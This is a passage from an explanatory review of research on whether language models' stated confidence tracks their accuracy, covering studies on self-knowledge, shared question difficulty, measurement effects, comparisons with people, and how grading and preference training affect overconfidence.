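| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

P(IK) worked well on new trivia questions but transferred unevenly to other tasks. On Lambada, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every question. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version whose training included arithmetic. Neither version had trained on the maths problems, where broader training improved AUROC but replaced underconfidence with overconfidence.

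P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Good hints raised P(IK) on maths problems, and bad hints also raised it, but by less.

The researchers recognized that P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is in general. To check, they compared two models of equal size, A and B, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's P(IK) averaged 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, both models would probably have been more confident about the same group of questions.

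However, each model had also trained on a record of its own successes, which could explain the difference. The researchers therefore trained both models on both records. The two models predicted model A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863, but model B predicted its own successes better than A predicted them (0.872 versus 0.846). This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, and Kadavath and colleagues called the results mixed.

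More recent support comes from research on models' internals. Kumaran and colleagues found that models store a separate evaluation of their answers, which drives stated confidence and can differ from the token probabilities. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) builds on this work and finds that the evaluation also helps models detect errors and predicts which ones they can correct. A model could hardly conclude that its answer was wrong if its confidence were simply the signal that selected the answer, because that signal is by definition strongest for the selected answer.

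### The shared-difficulty view

A student can predict her marks fairly well just by knowing which questions most students get wrong. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) and *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) argue that language models similarly predict whether their answers will be correct.

1. Language models tend to fail on the same questions, and they largely agree about which questions look hard.
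2. A model that relies on this shared sense of difficulty can have informative confidence without knowing anything particular about itself.
3. If a model did know its own strengths, it would predict its successes better than a comparable outsider could. When two models disagreed about whether they could answer a question, the more confident one would also tend to do better on it.
4. Xiao and colleagues found that models generally predict their own correctness no better than an unrelated model does, and Moran and Whiting found almost no link between relative confidence and relative performance among 20 models.

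Good calibration and discrimination in a single model are not enough to establish self-knowledge, because a model can achieve both by judging only how hard questions are in general. Suppose two models each answer 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Each gets 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones right, but they fail on different questions. Both assign 90% confidence to every easy question and 30% to every hard one. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.81, and swapping their confidence ratings would change neither result.

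Xiao and colleagues see no obvious reason why writing an answer should make a model better at judging it. Human forecasters improve by keeping track of their predictions, but a language model normally has no such record to consult. They conclude that predicting correctness is a skill a model can learn from the records of many models.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly found that a model's description of its own behaviour fitted other models about as well as it fitted the model itself. The answers were stable, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, so random variation doesn't explain the lack of self-knowledge. But a model could be poor at describing its behavioural traits and still be good at predicting whether its answers will be correct.

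Part of the dispute is about what should count as self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting define it as a model's ability to assess its own capabilities without using them, so a model that solves a maths problem before saying "yes, I can do this" doesn't qualify. That rule is sensible for testing whether models have insight into themselves, but someone who only wants to know which answers to trust has less reason to exclude a trial attempt, provided it isn't too slow or expensive. Moran and Whiting also asked for a single yes or no on each question, which can hide small differences in confidence.

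### The measurement view

Dai and Wang (2026) start *Beyond 0–100* from the fact that a stated confidence is itself generated text. They suspect that it may reflect the model's habits in producing numbers as much as the model's evaluation of itself.

1. Some numbers are more common than others in the text that models learn from, so a model may favour "95" whatever it knows about the answer.
2. A model that was mainly reporting a self-evaluation would adapt to a new scale. Dai and Wang found that models kept returning to round numbers on unusual scales, and that changing the scale changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.
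3. Measures of calibration are affected too. If nearly all answers get one of two or three numbers, most of the ECE bins are empty or nearly so, which makes the score depend even more on the choice of bins.
4. A difference in measured confidence is therefore good evidence of a difference in self-knowledge only if it survives changes in the prompt and the scale.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that a model may also seem to have gained metacognition through training when it has only adapted to a prompt template or found a shortcut that works on one benchmark.

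Kadavath and colleagues' experiments also provide evidence for the measurement view. When they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Including examples in the prompt did not fix these problems.

Confidence depends on more than the question. Dai and Wang found that it still ranked right answers above wrong ones reasonably well, even though models used few numbers to express it.

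### What models hold and what they express

Steyvers and Peters take a position between these views. They distinguish what a model internally "knows" from what it expresses, because token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. They compare token probabilities to how long rats wait for a reward. Rats can't state their confidence, but they wait longer when they are more likely to be right.

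The gap may exist because people prefer answers without expressions of uncertainty, and developers train models to match those preferences. Steyvers and Peters cite research in which rewarding models for conveying their uncertainty accurately to a listener improved discrimination.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested models with a task much like Hart's experiments on the feeling of knowing. After failing to produce a word, a model could report that it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, and the researchers checked separately whether it could recognise the word. Unlike people's feelings, the models' reports did not detectably predict recognition. When models were asked straight after the failure, their odds of claiming to know a word were 1.06 times as high for words they could recognise as for words they couldn't. A ratio of 1 would mean no relationship, and the margin of error was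 0.75 to 1.50, so a modest relationship remains possible. The ratio was 0.90 when models were asked in a new conversation.

Researchers can also look for unexpressed information in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states add to the signals available from the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding them raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, because the output signals were already close to perfect.

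*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined hidden states early in a model's reasoning, before it had committed to an answer. These states added little to predictions of which questions the model would answer correctly once the analysis accounted for difficulty. But they still separated right from wrong attempts at the same question, where difficulty is constant and can't explain the difference. This suggests that hidden states can contain information about how a particular attempt is going, even if they contain little advance information about the model's strengths.

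Researchers typically extract a signal from hidden states by training a separate program on marked answers, so finding the signal doesn't show that the model uses it. The model's behaviour is a more direct test of whether it does. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a model could answer a question or delegate it to a teammate. A model that can use its own confidence should delegate the questions it finds hard and answer the rest.

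### Where the views overlap and where they part

All three views can be partly right. Suppose that a model's confidence depends on how easy a question is for models in general ($E$) and on the model's own particular strength on that question ($S$), and that the prompt and scale determine how the total becomes a reported number ($g$):

$$\text{stated confidence}=g(E+S)+\text{noise}$$

The self-knowledge view requires $S$ to have a noticeable effect. The shared-difficulty view holds that $E$ accounts for nearly everything useful in a model's confidence. The measurement view holds that $g$ and the noise explain much of what researchers see. Kadavath and colleagues' results fit a mixture of the three views, with a small difference between models A and B, a good deal of shared difficulty and a strong effect of format.

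If a change of prompt affects only $g$, and $g$ always rises with the total, the change alters the level of confidence but not the order of the answers. Changing the temperature can have the same effect. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. On questions with two options, that setting turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%, so the first answer still ranks above the second. A scale that gives both answers "95" would lose the order as well.

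Comparisons between a model and an outsider are hard to interpret. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute between two groups. Binder and colleagues found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. Song and colleagues replied that models predict any similar model well, and that a model is most similar to itself. An outsider may also do better just because it knows more of the right answers.

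Any record of past answers with a realistic success rate can correct a model's overall level of confidence, even if the answers came from another model, so this correction is only weak evidence of self-knowledge. The evidence would be stronger if a model's own record helped it more than another model's record did to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct, and if an outsider reading the same record improved less.

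| Question | Self-knowledge view | Shared-difficulty view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a model predict its own answers better than an equally capable and informed outsider? | Yes, with a suitable method | No, or barely | Any advantage changes with the prompt and the measure |
| Does a model's own record help it more than another model's record? | Yes, because it can connect the record with what it already knows about itself | Hardly, because both records show which questions are hard | Either record can change the level of confidence, whatever the model knows about itself |
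| Does wording change the order of confidence or only its level? | Mostly the level | Mostly the level, with the order following general difficulty | Both, especially among answers with similar confidence |

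## Whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, compared with people's

Language models are overconfident on average, and like people they are most overconfident on hard questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions after registering their planned analyses. The models' average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct.

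Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps at length before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six were chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two versions of Llama 3.1. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and its confidence was the probability of the option it favoured. The average results for the 11 models depended heavily on the questions.

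| Question set | Task | Mean confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law school admission test | 84% | 59% |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
| SciQ | Science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 82% | 94% |

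A study with more reading questions and fewer logic puzzles could have concluded that models are underconfident.

On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and the two Gemini models solved at least 95%, while the other seven models solved 37% on average. Confidence differed much less, at 94% for the four strong models and 78% for the seven weak ones. The larger Llama model was more confident than GPT-o3 (90% against 82%) but got far fewer puzzles right (38% against 97%). These results cover only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because the researchers dropped every puzzle that any model had failed to answer in a usable form.

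Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token confidence in GPT-4o and the Llama models, and found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated. They acknowledge that this isn't a fair test of token confidence. The models wrote some reasoning before the final answer. Once that reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, so token confidence is high even if the reasoning was doubtful.

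### A lifespan task with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval to vary the difficulty of a question without changing its type. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model estimates the person's age at death, then gives the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A 20-year margin is easy, especially for someone who is already 80, and a 1-year margin is very hard.

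US government life tables give the true probability that a guess falls within the margin. Let $q_i$ be the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i$ the chance of surviving from the person's present age to age $i$. The probability that a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years is then

$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Suppose a man is 78, and men who reach 78, 79 and 80 have a 5%, 6% and 7% chance, respectively, of dying at that age. He dies at 78 with probability 5%, at 79 with probability 0.95 × 0.06 = 5.7%, and at 80 with probability 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.07 ≈ 6.3%. A guess that he will die at 79, give or take a year, is therefore right with probability 17%, and a well-calibrated model would give that guess a confidence of 17%.

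With the 1-year margin, models gave 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability of being correct was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, they gave 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. Luck can't explain this hard–easy effect, because the researchers set the difficulty and scored each guess by its true probability of being correct. Random error in the confidence ratings could still contribute, as it does in people.

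Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on this task, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150. Their guesses were only slightly more accurate, averaging 54.2% correct against 52.8% for chat models. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time. The advantage in calibration must therefore come almost entirely from how well reasoning models set their confidence. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence on average and barely adjusted it for difficulty.

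Some models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. The researchers used another model to check the written reasoning for signs of this. They found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from GPT-o3, and almost none of those from the two Claude Sonnet models. In the answers with no sign of the tables, the hard–easy effect remained, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o and 0.270 for Claude Haiku 3.

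Reasoning models aren't better calibrated on every task. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the supplied answers 96% confidence on average, though only 52% were right, and had the worst calibration of all 11 models.

### People and chatbots on the same questions

Michael and colleagues had no human participants. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies, run between late 2023 and early 2025, that gave people and chatbots the same questions. The studies used the most advanced free version of each chatbot available at the time.

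Two studies compared people's and models' confidence in their predictions of future events. In one, 502 people, ChatGPT and Google's Bard predicted the winners of American football games, then estimated how many of their predictions would be right. People estimated 58.7% and got 60.6%, ChatGPT estimated 67.1% and got 66.4%, and Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%. In the other, 106 people, ChatGPT and Gemini, Bard's successor, predicted the winners of nine Academy Awards. On average, people estimated they would get 4.29 right and got 3.65, ChatGPT estimated 5.83 and got 5.20, and Gemini both estimated and got 6.13.

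Gemini's perfect average is less informative than it seems. Its AUROC was 0.58, with a margin of error that included chance, so its confidence was little help in identifying the wrong predictions. It also made the same nine predictions 15 times, and chatbots tend to repeat their answers, so the 15 runs are more like one set of guesses, which could be lucky or unlucky, than like the guesses of 15 separate forecasters.

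The other three studies collected estimates before and after the task. Participants identified quick sketches, as in Pictionary, or answered trivia questions with two options, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The last study used unpublished facts about a university, such as which of two sports teams had the higher grades, so that nobody could look them up. Participants did a few practice questions with feedback before their first estimate, but got no feedback during the main task. Between 110 and 164 people took part in each study, and each chatbot did the sketches 30 times and the other tasks 100 times.

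| Task | Participant | Estimate before | Actually correct | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
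| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |
| 30 university questions | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 |

People lowered their estimates after every task, but ChatGPT and Gemini never did. Gemini's estimate for the sketches rose by more than four after it got almost all of them wrong. Claude Haiku was the only chatbot whose estimates were consistently more accurate after the task than before it.

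The contrast between people and chatbots is weaker than the averages suggest. People's revisions clearly improved their calibration only on the sketches, where the average person's error fell from 2.95 to 2.36. On the university questions, the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. On trivia, people became so pessimistic that they expected fewer than the 11 correct answers that guessing would give.

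The averages also make people's estimates look more accurate than they are, because individual errors cancel out. People's average estimate before the trivia was only 0.37 questions too low, but the typical person's estimate was off by 3.5 questions, about the same as ChatGPT's. Cash and colleagues compared people's and chatbots' individual errors 24 times across the five studies. The chatbots were better calibrated in 13 comparisons, worse in seven and about equal in four.

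Cash and colleagues explain the revisions with Koriat's idea that people judge their knowledge from cues. After a task, a person remembers how hard it felt and which answers came easily, while a chatbot has no such experience to draw on. This explanation fits the sketches well, but the evidence is indirect because the studies measured estimates, not cues. Oppenheimer said in the Psychonomic Society's podcast *The overconfidence of LLMs* that he and his co-authors may not entirely agree on whether people and models use the same processes.

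On AUROC, the chatbots beat people in ten of 28 comparisons, lost in four and did about as well in the rest. Some of these wins may come from answering more questions correctly. On the trivia, people's answers were little better than guesses and their AUROC was 0.50, which would make sense if many of their right answers were lucky. Claude Sonnet got 73% right and had an AUROC of 0.65. Gemini's result is harder to explain this way, because it answered fewer trivia questions correctly than people did and still had an AUROC of 0.62. On the sketches, Gemini's estimate of its total score was very inaccurate, but its AUROC was 0.74. That AUROC is based on fewer than 30 correct answers.

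The trivia results also fit the shared-difficulty view. Most pairs of chatbots were more confident about the same questions, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.64, but their confidence mostly correlated less with people's. On the other two tasks, people and chatbots largely agreed about which items were hard.

### Newer models and longer tasks

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 private questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Two models beat the human tester. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than someone would by guessing at random and reporting the true chance of being right.

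Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a person who is less accurate than a model can still get a better score. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19. A model that gets 70% right but always states 100% confidence scores 0.30.

Errors are also hard to find when a model is highly confident in nearly every answer. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* reports that GPT-4o expressed high confidence in 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones.

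Models differ widely in how often they decline questions they can't answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to classify made-up species, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. The models correctly declined 66% of the time, but the rate of invented answers ran from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 correctly declined 97.5% of the time. The test can't show whether a model is too cautious, because a model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score.

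Accurate confidence matters more when a task takes a long time, because a good estimate can prevent a wasted attempt. Oppenheimer said on the Psychonomic Society podcast that he had asked ChatGPT which publications had more than a 30% chance of accepting his opinion articles. He submitted to the ones it suggested, and about 5% accepted.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested prospective confidence on terminal tasks, such as repairing software or setting up a server, which a model does by typing commands. Each model read the task and estimated its probability of success before starting. The study averaged five estimates per task and compared the average with the results of up to 32 real attempts. It tested GLM-5.2, a large model, and two models small enough to run on a personal device, on an easier set of 100 tasks (TBLite) and a harder set of 89 (Terminal-Bench 2.1).

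| Model | TBLite: success rate | TBLite: overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models were overconfident, and the weakest was the most overconfident. But each model gave lower estimates on average for the second set, which was harder. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points between the sets and its average estimate fell by about 22, so most of its error was a constant overestimate. In contrast, Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty on the lifespan task.

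Estimates for single tasks could still be far off. On a task called token-auth-websocket, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B's estimate was closer on another task, where it predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, better than the small models' 0.30 to 0.40. But giving every task a 73% chance of success, which was GLM-5.2's overall success rate, would have scored slightly better, at about 0.20. The small models would also have scored better, at 0.25, by always predicting 50%.

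### Grading that rewards guessing

An article by the Association for Psychological Science suggests two reasons why a model might confidently give a wrong answer. It may not recognise the error, or it may "know" that the answer is doubtful and give it anyway because of how developers trained it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers train and select models with tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". For example, a model with a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

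A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline to answer.

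*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would place it higher. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

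The researchers also stated the scoring rule in the prompt for four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the lower threshold were right, and fewer than 90% at the higher one.

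These scores improved when the model answered each question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cares about leaderboards has a reason not to use it.

The argument explains well why models answer when they should decline, but it explains less well why a model states 95% confidence in a wrong answer, because ordinary tests don't score stated confidence. A model could guess on every question and state 10% confidence each time without lowering its score. The four models also stayed overconfident when the prompt told them that caution would be rewarded, so changing the instructions is not enough to undo whatever effect training has had.

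### Training on human preferences

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. Annotators pick the better of two answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this bias. An annotator who can't tell which of two answers is correct may pick the confident one, and the language model then learns to sound sure whether or not it is right.

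There is some evidence that calibration gets worse during reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues present results from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They attribute the initial calibration to how models learn to predict text. If a model systematically gave too much probability to some answers, shifting the probabilities would reduce its training penalty, so this training tends to remove the error.

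The comparison can't show that human preferences were the cause, because it covers reinforcement learning as a whole. It also concerns token probabilities, and a preference for a confident tone doesn't necessarily lead models to write "95%". If training made models more confident in general, their stated confidence would rise on easy questions as well as hard ones, yet models were underconfident on SciQ and the SAT questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated its trivia score both before and after the task, so commercial training doesn't always produce overconfidence.

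### Circuits that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce inflated confidence. They mainly tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on factual questions. The model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, kept the rest of the prompt the same and asked for the rating again.

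In some cases, the model's confidence fell sharply when the correct answer replaced the wrong one. The researchers used these cases to trace which internal components made the model prefer high confidence numbers to low ones. A small network of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of this preference. Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of it. Largely the same components mattered on all three sets of questions.

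Changing the activity of the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. On one set of questions about facts, two ways of doing so had these effects on the Llama model:

| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Replacing the components' activity with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Shifting the activity part of the way | 0.063 | 0.146 |

The answers were the same in every row because the researchers intervened only while the model was rating them. Replacing the activity gave the best ECE but not the best Brier score. This suggests that the replacement removed some of the ratings' information about which answers were right, and that the gentler shift kept more of it.

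These experiments are good evidence that a model's stated confidence can be too high because of how it produces the rating, even when its answers stay the same. This supports the measurement view, at least for small models. But finding the circuit doesn't tell us why training produced it. Rewards for guessing and a human preference for confident answers could both have contributed. To find the circuit, Zhao and colleagues chose cases where models were confident but wrong, so their results do little to explain why models are underconfident on easy questions.

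Michael and colleagues argue that models' confidence, like people's, is a noisy signal that responds too little to difficulty, which would explain the results at both ends of the scale. They suggest that reasoning models may do better for the same reason that people do better when they consider why they might be wrong. Their study doesn't test this. The brief reasoning that the prompt asked for can't explain the difference on the lifespan task, because the chat models had to write it too.

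## Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does

A model can judge its own answers well just by recognising hard questions. It has privileged self-knowledge only if it predicts its own correctness better than an outsider with the same information does.

Under a strict version of this test, proposed by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) in *Looking Inward*, a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with access to the first model's training data does not. A true report such as "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" would not count if the training data contained many corrections of the model's multiplication, because anyone who read them could say the same. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that cues in the question must not be enough to reveal the answer. They re-examined an experiment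 in which models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that classifiers given only the input text did just as well.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both get the same 50 right and the same 30 wrong. Of the remaining 20, A gets 10 right and B gets the other 10. If neither model has any self-knowledge, each might give 95% confidence to the 50 shared successes, 5% to the 30 shared failures and 50% to the 20 contested questions. If both have perfect self-knowledge, each gives 95% to every question it will get right and 5% to the rest. The table shows how well each model's confidence separates A's right answers from A's wrong ones.

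| Whose confidence | Questions | AUROC without self-knowledge | AUROC with self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | All 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| B's | All 100 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| A's | 20 contested | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B's | 20 contested | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A's own AUROC on all the questions is almost the same in both cases. Comparing A with B distinguishes the two cases, most clearly on the contested questions.

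### Twenty models and a yes-or-no question

Moran and Whiting compared 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly without some form of help, such as a Wikipedia passage or a list of options. The model replied yes or no, once per question. The questions came from six benchmarks: SQuAD (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), LegalBench (contracts), MATH and Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) and SciCode (scientific programming).

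Two models can rank questions in the same order of difficulty and still give different replies, because one answers yes more readily. Moran and Whiting therefore treated each reply as showing whether a hidden level of confidence passed the model's threshold, and estimated how the hidden levels correlate between models. A single common factor accounted for 55% of the variation on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. The models largely ranked factual questions in the same order of difficulty, and differed mainly in their thresholds. The result was less clear on LegalBench, which had two factors of similar size, and on mathematics and programming, where the replies didn't fit the statistical assumptions.

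Even if a shared factor explains some of the variation, self-knowledge could explain some of the rest. To test this, Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs, checking whether a model that answered yes for a question did better on it than one that answered no. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH.

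Even a high tau doesn't require a model to know its particular strengths. Suppose a strong model and a weak model rank 100 questions identically by difficulty. The strong model solves the easiest 80, the weak model solves the easiest 50, and each predicts success on exactly the questions it solves. On the 30 questions in between, the strong model correctly predicts success and the weak model correctly predicts failure, so tau is 1 although both models use the same ranking. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

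The two models in this example have accurate estimates of their overall accuracy, which is a kind of self-knowledge. But anyone could get that number from a test result, and the real models didn't estimate it well, since how often a model answered yes was a poor guide to how often it was right.

In another check, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each reply together with its result. This preserves how well each model judges itself but removes any agreement about which questions are hard. On every benchmark except MATH, the average tau was higher after shuffling. Shuffling would have made little difference if the models' judgements had mostly reflected their individual strengths. Without shuffling, two models are often confident and right about the same questions, so comparing them cancels out most of the information in their judgements.

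### Why mathematics looked different

On MATH, differences in confidence predicted differences in performance even between models of similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting traced this to pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, where the median tau was 0.129. They found no significant relationship in pairs where both models were of the same kind.

When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it first and based their reply on the attempt. The researchers counted a reply as an attempt if it had at least three of five features, such as mathematical notation, numbered steps and a length of more than 120 words. They had no labelled examples to test this method against, but they checked a sample by hand and found a large difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

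An outsider could also read a written attempt, so it isn't privileged information. It is less clear why the relationship disappeared between two reasoning models, since each should sometimes detect that it is stuck. Moran and Whiting say they would expect this if both models were calculating rather than introspecting. Alternatively, two strong models may differ on too few of these problems to show a relationship.

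### What yes-or-no replies can miss

Moran and Whiting asked one or two models per benchmark the same confidence question 20 times, with randomness turned up, and used the share of yes replies as a finer measure of the model's confidence than a single yes or no. They compared it with the share of all the models that had said yes when asked once, and with a simple classifier. The classifier used features of the question and of the model's reasoning about whether it could answer, such as the number of words like "maybe". The table shows how well each measure predicted the model's correctness, as AUROC.

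| Benchmark | Model | Its own 20 replies | All models' replies | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

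The models' combined replies did at least as well as the model's own replies in every row. The comparison somewhat favours the combined replies, because combining many models averages out their individual errors, while repeating the question to one model leaves its systematic errors in place. Still, if a model had much private knowledge of its strengths, its own replies should have done better in at least one row. The classifier had the advantage of learning from marked answers. Its success on LegalBench suggests that the question and the model's reasoning contained information that the model's yes-or-no reply did not reflect.

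Moran and Whiting also tested whether the questions that more models said they could answer were the ones that more models got right. On SQuAD, the correlation was 0.59 across all questions. It fell to 0.23 when they kept only contentious questions, which between 10% and 90% of models got right and between 10% and 90% said they could answer. On Omni-MATH, it fell from 0.43 to 0.08.

The correlation is bound to fall somewhat on contentious questions because they vary less in difficulty. Similarly, height predicts skill at basketball less well among professionals than among the general public, because professionals are nearly all tall. By the standard formula for selection on one variable, this would explain the whole fall on SQuAD if the contentious questions had about a third of the original spread in difficulty. The correlation barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.34, in a second version of the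 test, where the prompt said that the model had solved a MATH problem with help and asked whether it could have done so without. Contentious questions are the right ones for finding self-knowledge, but results on them understate how useful a model's confidence is on an ordinary mix of questions.

### Answering or passing the question to a teammate

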